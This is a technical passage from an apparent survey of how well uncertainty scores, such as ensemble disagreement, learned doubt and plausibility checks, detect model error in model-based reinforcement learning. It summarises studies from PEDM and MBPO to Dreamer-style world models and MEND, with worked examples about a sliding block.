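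Nasvytis and colleagues found a similar gap when they combined PEDM with a CUSUM rule designed to raise a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. On three severe changes to Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.95, but the alarm took more than 190 steps to go off in episodes of about 200. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also sets a threshold, using conformal calibration with a learned transition model.

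Even an immediate alarm comes after the first step the model mispredicts. Suppose the agent lets the block coast at 0.5 m/s towards a ledge 6 m away. On the dry floor the block would stop after 4.5 m, but on ice it would slide almost 50 m. The agent can detect the ice from the first residual, when the block is still 5.5 m from the ledge. But if the agent can only push forwards, it can't keep the block from going over.

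In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how often alarms come early enough to help. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and carry it to a target. The researchers made the box larger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the table's edge or made it move. Whenever the robot dropped the object, they replayed the episode, stopping the arm earlier each time until it no longer dropped the object. To prevent the drop, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps beforehand on average, depending on the change.

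PEDM separated normal from changed episodes with an average AUROC of 0.90, but it raised the alarm in time for only 65% of the preventable drops. A recurrent predictor did so for 55%, and a nearest-neighbour score did so for 52%. For the moving box, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 but raised the alarm in time for only 29% of preventable drops.

PEDM also raised alarms in 81% of the cases where there was no drop to prevent. In many of these cases, it had correctly detected a harmless change. With the heavier box, for example, the robot still completed the task in 82 of 100 episodes. Stopping for every detected change would have prevented many successful attempts.

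An alarm's value also depends on what the agent can do next. The moving box led to 68 drops, and stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of them, however early the alarm came.

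## Does one-step disagreement warn of errors that build up over a rollout?

An agent can't compute residuals until it has acted, so to check a plan beforehand it has to rely on scores such as ensemble disagreement. Disagreement is measured for one prediction at a time, but a plan depends on a chain of predictions. An early error may fade or grow along the chain, depending on the dynamics, and the score at that step doesn't show which.

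### How a small error grows

Let $f$ be the true dynamics without noise and $\hat f$ the model. After $t$ steps of the same actions, the real state is $s_t$ and the imagined one is $\hat s_t$. Suppose one step of the true dynamics stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$, and the model's one-step error is at most $e$ wherever the rollout goes. The gap $d_t=\lVert\hat s_t-s_t\rVert$ then satisfies

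$$d_{t+1}\le\lVert\hat f(\hat s_t)-f(\hat s_t)\rVert+\lVert f(\hat s_t)-f(s_t)\rVert\le e+L\,d_t.$$

The gap starts at zero, so after $h$ steps

$$d_h\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1})=e\,\frac{L^h-1}{L-1}.$$

For $L=1$ the sum is $he$. The same bound holds if $L$ is the model's own stretch factor and $e$ bounds the model's error at the states the real system visits.

With $e=0.01$ and $h=20$, the bound is 0.57 for $L=1.1$ and 0.088 for $L=0.9$. The sliding block has $L=0.9$, because friction shrinks any difference in speed by a tenth at each step. A pole balanced upright has $L$ above 1, because a slight lean grows. The same one-step error, and therefore the same score, can lead to rollout errors that differ by a factor of 6.5. After 50 steps the factor is about 117.

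Errors can also grow when the true dynamics dampen them, because a rollout that drifts from the real path may reach states where the model is worse. If the one-step error rises by $c$ for each unit of drift, the growth factor becomes $L+c$. With $L=0.9$ and $c=0.2$, the growth factor is 1.1, and the bound after 20 steps rises from 0.088 to 0.57. The effect is smaller for the block with a fitted coefficient of 0.91. The model's one-step error there is 0.01 times the speed, so $c=0.01$ and the growth factor is 0.91. With these values, the formula reproduces the gap from the first example, which levels off at 0.11 m/s.

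Disagreement can reveal a rollout's drift if the ensemble members' predictions diverge at the new states. But the drift doesn't always continue. Lu and colleagues found that errors came in spikes, from which the model often recovered. In some image-based world models, a wrong rollout returns to familiar latent states.

### Why one-step scores don't add up

An obvious way to score a whole rollout is to add up the disagreement at each step. Suppose the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.01 at every step. Adding the variances over 20 steps gives 0.002, or a standard deviation of 0.045. For a one-dimensional system whose errors $e_t$ can be positive or negative, the variance of the gap actually follows

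$$\mathrm{Var}(d_{t+1})=L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(d_t)+\mathrm{Var}(e_t)+2L\,\mathrm{Cov}(d_t,e_t).$$

Adding the scores is correct only if $L=1$ and each new error is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so that the covariance is zero. A network that has learned the wrong friction makes errors in the same direction step after step, so they reinforce one another. The table shows the standard deviation of the gap after 20 steps in the two extreme cases.

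| $L$ | Sum of one-step variances | Independent errors | Same error at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

Chua and colleagues simulate how uncertainty spreads instead of using the sum. Their planner, PETS, makes many copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from an ensemble member's predicted distribution. In the TS1 version, each particle picks a new member at random at every step. In TS∞, it keeps the same member for the whole rollout.

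TS∞ treats each member as a complete candidate for the true dynamics, which stay the same over time. If each member has a constant error, TS∞ reproduces the last column of the table, apart from the environment's noise. In that case, TS1 reproduces the column for independent errors, so its spread is about four times too small when $L$ is 0.9 or 1.1. Because each particle stays with one member under TS∞, the variance at any step can also be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, as for a single prediction. Neither version can show an error that all members share.

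Moment matching is an older alternative that replaces the predicted states after each step with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. It is compact, but it doesn't record which ensemble member produced each state, so it treats successive errors as independent. It also merges distinct outcomes. If half the particles stop well before a ledge and half go far over it, the Gaussian is centred between the two groups, where there are no particles.

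### Keeping every rollout short

If errors grow with length, the simplest remedy is to stop early. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts rollouts from recorded states and runs them for $k$ steps under the current policy. Soft Actor-Critic then learns from the generated transitions. With the same symbols as in their earlier bound, the real return falls short of the return from these branched rollouts by at most

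$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\Big(2+\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\Big)\epsilon_\pi+k\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)\right].$$

Inside the brackets, each additional rollout step removes $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and adds $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$. The amount added is at least as large as the amount removed, so the bound is best at $k=0$, where the model is not used.

Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, because models often generalise to a new policy's states better than the bound assumes. They replaced $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$ with an estimate $\epsilon_{m'}$ of the error under the new policy. Adding a step to a $k$-step rollout then helps as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$ and $\epsilon_{m'}=0.05$, the best length is 69 steps. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound still allows a shortfall of about 1,700 at that length,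 although no return can exceed 100. The revised bound therefore gives a reason to use a model but can't reliably be used to choose the rollout length.

In practice, short rollouts worked well. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match Soft Actor-Critic's performance at three million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, though fixed one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. MBPO gives every rollout the same length at a given stage of training, regardless of how much the ensemble disagrees.

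### Stopping where the members disagree

MACURA, a 2024 algorithm by Frauenknecht and colleagues, varies the rollout length with the state. It computes the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence at each step and ends the rollout when the divergence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, MACURA takes the 95th percentile of the divergences after the first step of many parallel rollouts, averages this percentile over past rounds and multiplies the average by a factor that engineers tune for each task.

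The rule is meant to keep rollouts in a region where the model's one-step error is small. If $\Delta$ is the largest total variation distance between predicted and true next-state distributions in that region, a rollout whose last step is $T$ overstates the return by at most

$$2r_{\max}\,\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T}(t+1)\,\gamma^t.$$

The factor $t+1$ appears because every earlier step may have added to the error. With $\Delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the model can overstate a ten-step return by about 1.0, when the return is at most 9.6. Over 100 steps it can overstate the return by 54, when the return is at most 63. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore limit rollouts to ten steps, even when the members never disagree. They also assume that the networks can represent the true dynamics, which the linear networks could not do for the brake.

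MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots, especially the more complex ones, and often ended with a better policy than Soft Actor-Critic. When Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced MACURA's score with the leave-one-out score, learning broke down on the humanoid robot. Overly strict thresholds also destabilised learning, probably because they left the agent with too narrow a range of data. No rollout exceeded ten steps, so these results show that disagreement can be used to choose among short rollouts, but they don't test whether it can detect errors that build up over long ones.

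### Keeping a running total of lost information

With Infoprop, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues track how model error builds up over a whole rollout (*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They criticise TS1 for mixing ensemble disagreement into the simulated noise, which makes the imagined environment look more random than the real one, and more so with each step.

Infoprop first combines the members' predictions into one Gaussian, giving more weight to members that predict less noise. In one dimension, let $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ be its mean and variance, and $\delta^2$ the variance of the members' means around $\bar\mu$. The method samples a state $\hat s$ from a random member and treats it as a noisy message about what the real environment would have done. The next imagined state comes from a Gaussian with

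$$\text{mean }\;\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad\text{variance }\;(1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2,\qquad K=\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\delta^2}.$$

The total variance over many samples is $K^2(\bar\sigma^2+\delta^2)+(1-K)\bar\sigma^2=\bar\sigma^2$, so the disagreement no longer inflates the simulated noise. The leftover variance $(1-K)\bar\sigma^2$ measures how uncertain the real state remains once $\hat s$ is known, and it is zero if the members agree perfectly. The entropy of this remaining uncertainty is the information lost at that step.

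Infoprop ends a rollout when the loss at a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on the recorded data, or when the total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, roughly the combined loss of 100 of the model's most precise predictions. It checks both limits separately for each state variable.

The running total can stop a rollout that has lost a little at every step, which a one-step threshold would miss. But it is based on the assumptions that model error is new noise at each step and that the model has negligible bias. If every ensemble member has learned a coefficient of 0.91 for the block, they agree perfectly and the total stays at its minimum while the imagined speed drifts 0.11 m/s too high. The total also contains no stretch factor, so equal losses count equally for the block and the balancing pole. Finally, the leftover variance cannot exceed $\bar\sigma^2$, so in the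 earlier ensemble example it would be only 11 times higher at 3 m/s than at 0.5 m/s, although disagreement was 2,000 times higher.

On Hopper, Infoprop's rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed close to the distribution of real states, while MBPO's rollouts spread widely after 11 steps. The full algorithm did at least as well as MACURA and clearly better than MBPO on several tasks, and its rollouts were longer on all of them except the four-legged robot. Learning was unstable on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the networks that estimate future reward overfitted, which better rollouts alone would not prevent.

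Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) later used Infoprop to train a small unicycle robot to race, in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. After 11 minutes of real driving, the robot's policy substantially outperformed a conventional model predictive controller.

### Failures at the end of a rollout

Stopping a rollout early creates a different problem, which can occur even if the model is perfect. Algorithms such as MBPO train a value network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return that follows a state and action. For each transition, they move its estimate towards

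$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

The network learns from its own estimate at the next state $s'$, which is called bootstrapping. That estimate gets corrected only if $s'$ is also the starting state of some transition. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that some states never appear as starting states. A rollout can reach these edge-of-reach states only at its last step, whatever policy it follows.

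Suppose rollouts for the block start at speeds up to 1 m/s, last three steps and allow pushes of up to 0.5 m/s. The highest possible speeds after one, two and three steps are 1.4, 1.76 and 2.08 m/s, so any speed above 1.76 m/s can occur only in the final state of a rollout. If the value network predicts an enormous return at those speeds, no transition starts there to correct it, and the policy will learn to reach them. Ensemble disagreement can't reveal this error, because every prediction of the next speed may be exactly right.

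Sims and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the learned model in MOBILE, a leading offline method, with the true simulator. MOBILE penalises differences between ensemble members, so the penalty dropped to zero. Its score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one Hopper dataset and from at least 87 to below 8 on all three Walker2d datasets. Scores on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets barely changed. In a simpler environment, where rollouts covered 10 steps of a 30-step task, inserting the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, only 0.4% of all states, was enough to restore learning.

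The proposed remedy is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. These networks disagree strongly at edge-of-reach states, where none of them is trained. With the true simulator, the method scored between 76 and 109 on the same nine datasets.

Sims and colleagues found that penalties based on dynamics models correlate with disagreement about value, since both tend to rise far from the data. A penalty can therefore improve a policy by keeping it away from edge-of-reach states, even if the model's predictions there are accurate. This makes the improvement weaker evidence that disagreement detects model error. They add that the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that model error and the edge-of-reach problem may both matter elsewhere. A planner that only adds up predicted rewards over a fixed horizon avoids the edge-of-reach problem because it doesn't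 bootstrap.

### Do long rollouts need strong penalties?

Edge-of-reach errors give a reason to prefer longer rollouts. Over $H$ imagined steps, the target for the value network becomes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H\,Q(\hat s_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat r$ are the predicted rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value estimate at the end has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. A longer rollout relies less on that estimate and more on the dynamics model.

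*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEUBAY, an offline method based on this trade-off. A rollout can last a full episode, but it stops early if disagreement exceeds a threshold. NEUBAY does not otherwise penalise disagreement. Each rollout uses a single member of a 100-member ensemble throughout, as in TS∞. The networks also normalise their internal features, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without this normalisation, predictions on one HalfCheetah dataset diverged after about ten steps.

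The best threshold was the highest disagreement in the training data. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, this threshold let a quarter of the rollouts run for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Stricter thresholds lowered the average score across twelve standard datasets.

| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | Average score |
|---|---|
| The maximum in the training data | 80.1 |
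| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 |

A more cautious detector made the policies much worse. The value estimates on failed runs were far too high, which is consistent with short rollouts relying too much on untrained values at their ends.

Ni and colleagues highlight the rank correlation between disagreement and accumulated error for only one dataset, where it was 0.80. Some of that correlation may reflect the step number, as it did in Khan and Šiljak's image-based model, where the correlation at a fixed step was weaker later in the rollout.

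Other researchers have argued that long rollouts work best with strong penalties. Ni and colleagues report that ADM-v2, a 2026 method that simulates entire episodes, gained most from long rollouts when the penalty was strong and could do worse with them when the penalty was weak. MOReL, an earlier method, supports rollouts of up to 500 steps. It moves the imagined agent to a heavily penalised final state whenever disagreement is too high, so it never bootstraps from an uncertain state. MOPO has a milder penalty and still bootstraps from uncertain states, which limits it to very short rollouts.

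NEUBAY shows that a strong penalty isn't always necessary. Adding a small one left its average score almost unchanged at 80.4, while the two strongest lowered it to 73.1 and 57.4. These results are compatible with ADM-v2's because NEUBAY cuts off uncertain rollouts while ADM-v2 completes them, and a method that continues through uncertain states needs a penalty more than one that stops. MBPO's poor results with 200 and 500 steps don't establish whether a strong penalty is necessary, since MBPO used fixed rollout lengths and lacked NEUBAY's other changes.

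But long rollouts are not clearly better overall. The best penalised method in Ni and colleagues' comparison averaged 83.6 on the same twelve datasets, slightly more than NEUBAY. On a set of maze tasks with rare rewards, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best model-based alternative averaged 64.9. The effect of a penalty also varied by dataset. Adding one raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one Hopper dataset, but the datasets that gained most each needed a different penalty weight. Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's main settings by running policies in the real environment, which an agent restricted to recorded data cannot do.

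## What changes when the model is learned from images?

For the sliding block, ensemble disagreement and model error are both in metres per second, so we can compare them directly. An agent that observes the block through a camera instead predicts latent vectors, and its ensemble disagreement is the difference between those predictions. The numbers in the vectors have no fixed physical meaning, and the encoder that produces them may have discarded information that determines what happens next.

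### Two ways to build a world model

Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn their behaviour in imagined rollouts, uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The RSSM's latent state combines a deterministic part $h_t$, which captures long-term structure, with a stochastic part $z_t$, which represents uncertainty (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026). A recurrent network updates $h_t$ at every step from the previous latent state and action. The model needs this memory because a single image shows where the block is but not how fast it is moving.

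The model makes a prediction $p(z_t\mid h_t)$ before the image $x_t$ arrives and a better-informed estimate $q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$ afterwards.

During training, the model must reconstruct the image and the reward from the latent state, and the loss term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ penalises the gap between the estimate $q$ and the prediction $p$. This term trains the model to predict upcoming observations, but it also favours latent states that are easy to predict, so they can lose details that are not. Imagined rollouts have no images, so they use only $p$.

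The other main design adds a predictor to a pretrained, frozen image encoder. In DINO-WM, the encoder turns each image into 256 patches of 384 numbers each, and the predictor learns to minimise the squared distance between its output and the encoding of the next image. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for such models, notes that freezing the encoder prevents collapse. An encoder trained on that distance alone could map every image to the same vector, which would reduce both prediction error and ensemble disagreement to zero. DINO-WM's predictor outputs a single point without a variance, so Khan and Šiljak had to train several predictors to get any uncertainty score before acting.

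### Where the ensemble goes

The cheapest option is to keep one world model and train several small networks beside it. Plan2Explore, introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), does this to reward exploration. Each small network, or head, predicts the next latent vector from the current latent state. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) writes out the score as the variance of the $K$ predictions, averaged over the $N$ numbers in the vector:

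$$u(s_t)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}_{k}\big[f_k(s_t)\big]_n .$$

LOMPO, an offline method from 2021, trains an ensemble of latent dynamics models and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the imagined reward, as MOPO does for physical states.

With one-step heads, the single world model generates the whole rollout, and the heads only predict one step ahead from each state it reaches. Their disagreement at step 30 is therefore the spread of their predictions from one shared state, and it doesn't include their differences over the previous 29 steps. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured the effect of a similar arrangement in the ANYmal D model, which has a recurrent state but no images. When each head continued its own rollout instead of receiving the shared average, the share of errors within one standard deviation after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still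 well below 68%.

The ensemble's variance also depends on the scale of the latent numbers. Multiplying every latent number by ten, and adjusting the predictor and decoder to match, leaves the model's images and rewards unchanged but makes the variance across its heads 100 times larger. The scale can also differ within a vector. For example, one latent number might hold the block's speed in metres per second and another the brightness of the floor from 0 to 100. A standard deviation of 1 in predicted brightness would then add 1 to the sum of variances, whereas the ensemble's strong disagreement about speed at 3 m/s added only 0.08.

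The geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this dependence on scale by dividing by the predicted noise. But its values still can't be converted into metres, and each latent number's weight now depends on its noise estimate. The latent space also changes as the world model trains, so a threshold chosen at one checkpoint may be wrong at the next.

### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

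Berger and colleagues tested whether one-step heads can detect errors that build up in an RSSM. They trained Dreamer agents from images on four simulated control tasks (a cart-pole, a cheetah, a hopper and a walker), five times each, with both Gaussian and categorical versions of $z_t$. They computed the uncertainty score from five heads, using the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. To measure physical error, they trained a decoder along with the model to convert latent states into body positions. They then replayed the imagined actions in the simulator from the same start and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's.

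For each trained agent, they chose ten familiar starting states, where the heads disagreed least, and ten unfamiliar ones, where they disagreed most. They ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state. Physical error grew in rollouts from both kinds of state. Uncertainty stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it began high and soon fell to the same low level, even as the error kept growing. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions from familiar states remained accurate, and those from unfamiliar states improved.

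They attribute this to the transition model acting as an attractor, which draws rollouts towards latent regions that the training data cover well. Suppose a world model was trained on the block moving only at speeds up to 1 m/s, and a kick sends it to 3 m/s. With no further push, the block's actual speeds over the next three steps are about 2.70, 2.43 and 2.19 m/s. A model with an attractor might predict 1.6, 1.0 and 0.9 m/s. By the third step the predicted speed is within the training range, so the heads agree, even though it is 1.29 m/s too low.

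The same pull toward familiar regions could explain why imagined rewards were too high. A trained agent collects much of its data while performing well, so familiar regions tend to have high rewards, and a stumbling cheetah may return to a full run in the imagined rollout but not in the environment. Berger and colleagues measured reward over 1,000 random starts per agent, not just the unfamiliar ones, and found that imagined rollouts systematically overestimated it, while predictions that received new images did not.

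The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence that uncertainty and error diverge. It consists of two-dimensional maps of the latent space in which rollouts from unfamiliar starts join the main flow of rollouts from familiar ones. Berger and colleagues call these maps qualitative and leave a formal account of the mechanism to future work. They suspect the attractor comes from how such models learn their latent space, in which case a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix it.

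Part of the fall in uncertainty may also come from the test's design. The unfamiliar starts were chosen because the score was high there, so it was likely to fall afterward. Some of those starts came from rollouts that replayed actions no longer suited to the imagined state. From then on, the trained policy chose its own, more familiar actions. Neither point applies to the familiar starts, where error grew while the score barely changed. But that result can be explained without an attractor, since unstable dynamics can enlarge small errors at states where the heads rightly agree.

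Disagreement in Khan and Šiljak's frozen-encoder ensemble rose roughly in a straight line over 50 imagined steps, with no sign of an attractor. It was still a poor guide to physical error, because its rank correlation with that error at a given step fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 by the end. With unusual action sequences, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as with ordinary ones (99 pixels instead of 38), but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower for the unusual actions than for the ordinary ones.

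The two studies differ in task, architecture and ensemble (Khan and Šiljak used three complete predictors instead of heads on one model), so comparing them can't show which design choice produces an attractor. Together they show that a score can fail over long rollouts whether it falls or rises.

### When the latent state lacks the information

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a condition that they call state sufficiency. If two moments have the same latent state, they must also have the same physical state:

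$$z_t=z'_{t'}\;\Rightarrow\; s_t=s'_{t'}.$$

The encoder that outputs 1 for every speed above 1 m/s fails this condition. No score computed from the latent state and action can then separate the two situations, and the model makes the same prediction for both. If the true outcomes are $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the prediction is $\hat y$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lvert\hat y-y_1\rvert+\lvert\hat y-y_2\rvert\ge\lvert y_1-y_2\rvert,$$

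so the prediction is wrong by at least half the difference in one of them. Take an encoder that uses only the current image, and a block that is either at rest or moving at 1 m/s when the camera catches it at the same spot. One second later the two blocks are about 0.9 m apart. Ensemble members trained on equal numbers of both cases will all predict a point near the middle, 0.45 m from either truth, and they will agree about it.

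Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-jointed arm, and found that models trained on images repeatedly estimated velocity poorly. An agent can earn high reward despite such errors. When the researchers removed TD-MPC2's learned reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone, the image-based versions for the pendulum and cart-pole lost most of their performance. The latent states they predicted had almost no relation to the ones encoded from later images.

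A score with access to other information can still work. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, a change in friction or a sluggish pusher was hard to detect from the encoded frames (an AUROC of about 0.6) but easier to detect from the raw pixels (0.88). A residual may also help, because it uses the next image, which shows whether the block has moved. The residual fails only if the encoder also discards the difference in the outcome.

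Information can also fade after encoding. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained an RSSM on simulated driving, along with a small network that predicts from the latent state whether there is an obstacle ahead. The network's AUROC was 0.85 with the current image available, 0.79 after one imagined step, and 0.71 after fifteen. The car avoided none of the obstacles unless the planner received their coordinates from the simulator.

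Disagreement among five heads separated rollouts with an obstacle from those without one at an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the heads all lose obstacles in the same way. The test doesn't quite establish this, because the heads of an ensemble that predicted obstacles perfectly would also agree, whether or not there was an obstacle. A direct test would check whether disagreement rises in the rollouts that lose the obstacle. Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model, and they acknowledge that some of the decline may come from using a readout on predictions when it was trained on estimates.

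### Checking the model against the value network

One way around arbitrary latent units is to measure disagreement in units of return. Agents like Dreamer already have a value network $\hat v$, which estimates the return from a latent state. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compare its direct estimate with estimates that first run the model for $k$ steps:

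$$\hat v_k(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\,\hat r_{i+1}+\gamma^k\,\hat v(\hat s_k).$$

If the model and the value network are both exactly right, the estimate is the same for every $k$. The score is the standard deviation of the estimates across several values of $k$, and it needs no extra networks.

For the block with no pushes and $\gamma=0.9$, the correct value is 4.74 times the speed. At 0.5 m/s, a well-trained agent estimates 2.37 for every $k$. Suppose that at 3 m/s the model still predicts correctly, but the value network, which has never seen such a speed, returns 5. The estimates for $k=0$ to $3$ are then 5.0, 7.2, 8.9 and 10.3, with a standard deviation of 2.0, while the correct value is 14.2. Only the value network is wrong here, but the score doesn't distinguish its errors from the dynamics model's. The score could still be useful at edge-of-reach states, where errors in value can't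 be detected from disagreement about dynamics.

Filos and colleagues tested the score on five video games with randomly generated levels. It was low on training levels and higher on new ones, and the gap narrowed as the agent trained on more levels. They also used the score as an exploration bonus for Dreamer on a walking task where small rewards were set to zero. At one setting, Dreamer scored 570 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the value estimates raised this to 690, and adding the inconsistency bonus raised it to 1,000. A bonus from an ensemble of value networks gave 980, and one from an ensemble of models gave 730. Each figure averages three runs. These experiments show that the score responds to novelty and helps exploration, but they don't measure how well it ranks the model's errors.

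The score has a serious weakness in Dreamer, which trains its value network only on the model's own rollouts. Suppose the model has learned a speed coefficient of 0.91 instead of 0.90. A value network trained on its rollouts learns a value of 5.03 times the speed, which is about 6% too high, but all the estimates agree, so the score misses the error. Like disagreement, the score stays the same on ice if the latent state is familiar.

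### Learning how much evidence a prediction has

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, change the world model so that it learns a measure of doubt. Their method applies to models with categorical latent variables, such as DreamerV3, where each of 32 variables takes one of 32 values. For each variable, the network outputs one number per value, and a standard model converts these numbers into probabilities. Wen and colleagues instead convert them into non-negative amounts of evidence $e_i$, and define doubt as

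$$u=\frac{W}{W+\sum_i e_i},$$

where $W$ is a constant, 2 for DreamerV3. If evidence were a simple count, a state and action seen eight times would have a doubt of 0.2, and a pair never seen would have a doubt of 1, even if the state and the action were each familiar separately. By the same formula, standard DreamerV3 treats every prediction as if it rested on 198 observations.

A neural network doesn't count how often each state and action appears in the data, so the training loss has to make evidence behave like a count. An added term pulls all evidence towards zero, while fitting the recorded transitions keeps it higher where there are data. The proof that this works treats each state and action separately, but in a real network they share parameters, so whether uncertainty rises where data are scarce has to be tested.

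The method then multiplies the trust of each step along the rollout. A step with doubt $u$ has a trust of $(1-u)/(1-0.01)$, so a doubt of 0.40 gives a trust of 0.61. After two such steps, the rollout's trust is 0.37, and it cannot rise again later in the rollout. A rollout that leaves the data and drifts back to familiar states therefore does not regain its trust, which addresses the problem that Berger and colleagues found.

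Wen and colleagues trained agents in a maze with a sealed room, then opened the room. The table gives each of four world models' AUROC for distinguishing views of the new room from familiar views. An AUROC below 0.5 means the new room tended to score as more familiar than the rest of the maze.

| World model | Learned doubt | Latent ensemble | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
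| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The room had the same wall textures as the rest of the maze, which may be why it looked so ordinary by most of the other scores. A second test replaced the real actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. Uncertainty rose in every combination of model and task, with increases ranging from 15% to more than fivefold.

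Both tests concern novelty. The best evidence on model error comes from a third experiment, in which Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted fifth of imagined steps and measured the error of the rest. Over whole rollouts, discarding the latest steps worked just as well. When they compared only steps at the same depth, discarding by trust still removed up to 23% of the error on three control tasks, while discarding by entropy removed almost none on two of them. Trust therefore carries a modest amount of information about error beyond the step number.

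Repainting a room without moving any walls also raised doubt. In a demonstration with one pair of runs, an agent with a rule to turn back from the repainted area reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without the rule. The rise in doubt was useful because the policy navigated poorly among the unfamiliar colours, but the layout and the laws of motion had not changed. Doubt, too, can respond to ice only if the ice changes the latent state.

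### Checking whether a predicted latent state is plausible

The last alternative leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network to check its output. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of successive latent states from real recordings, adds random noise to the second, and trains a network to predict the noise. This training needs no examples of wrong predictions, and it teaches the network the direction and distance back to a plausible next state. Given a world model's prediction, the network estimates the correction needed, and a large correction counts as a warning.

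The method was tested on DINO-WM in two navigation tasks, and the half of DINO-WM's predictions with the larger errors counted as wrong. The AUROC was 0.80 in a room divided by a wall and 0.69 in a maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a single Gaussian fitted to valid latent states. The method was not compared with an ensemble. Because DINO-WM's latent state is a grid of image patches, the network can also identify which patches are wrong, and it did this better in the maze than in the room. Using the network's output to correct the predictions reduced latent error by only 6% and 3% in the two tasks.

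The small corrections also reflect a limit on detection. Alrasheed and colleagues split each error into a part that leads away from the set of valid next states and a part that leads along it, and their method can detect only the first. The score also ignores the action, and adding the action did not improve detection. If a world model fails to account for a push and predicts that the block will coast, the predicted state looks plausible because a block could really reach it. A dry-floor prediction made on ice looks plausible for the same reason, as probably does a rollout that an attractor has pulled back among familiar states.

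## What happens when an agent acts on these scores?

An agent can subtract an uncertainty score from the reward, end imagined rollouts where the score is high, replace a risky action just before executing it, or seek out high scores to gather data. Each use changes which states the agent visits, so a score that tracked model error well in a test may track it less well afterwards.

### Penalties and early endings

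*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared a method that penalises the maximum aleatoric score with MBPO, which has no penalty. Across twelve D4RL datasets, the penalty raised the average result from 23.5 to 36.7 and improved results on eleven. On the twelfth, a Hopper dataset that includes expert behaviour, it lowered the result from 56.0 to 23.7, though the unpenalised runs varied widely.

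A penalized agent can still go beyond its data. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, but the new reward was for running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best recorded episode (2,312), while MBPO scored 14.

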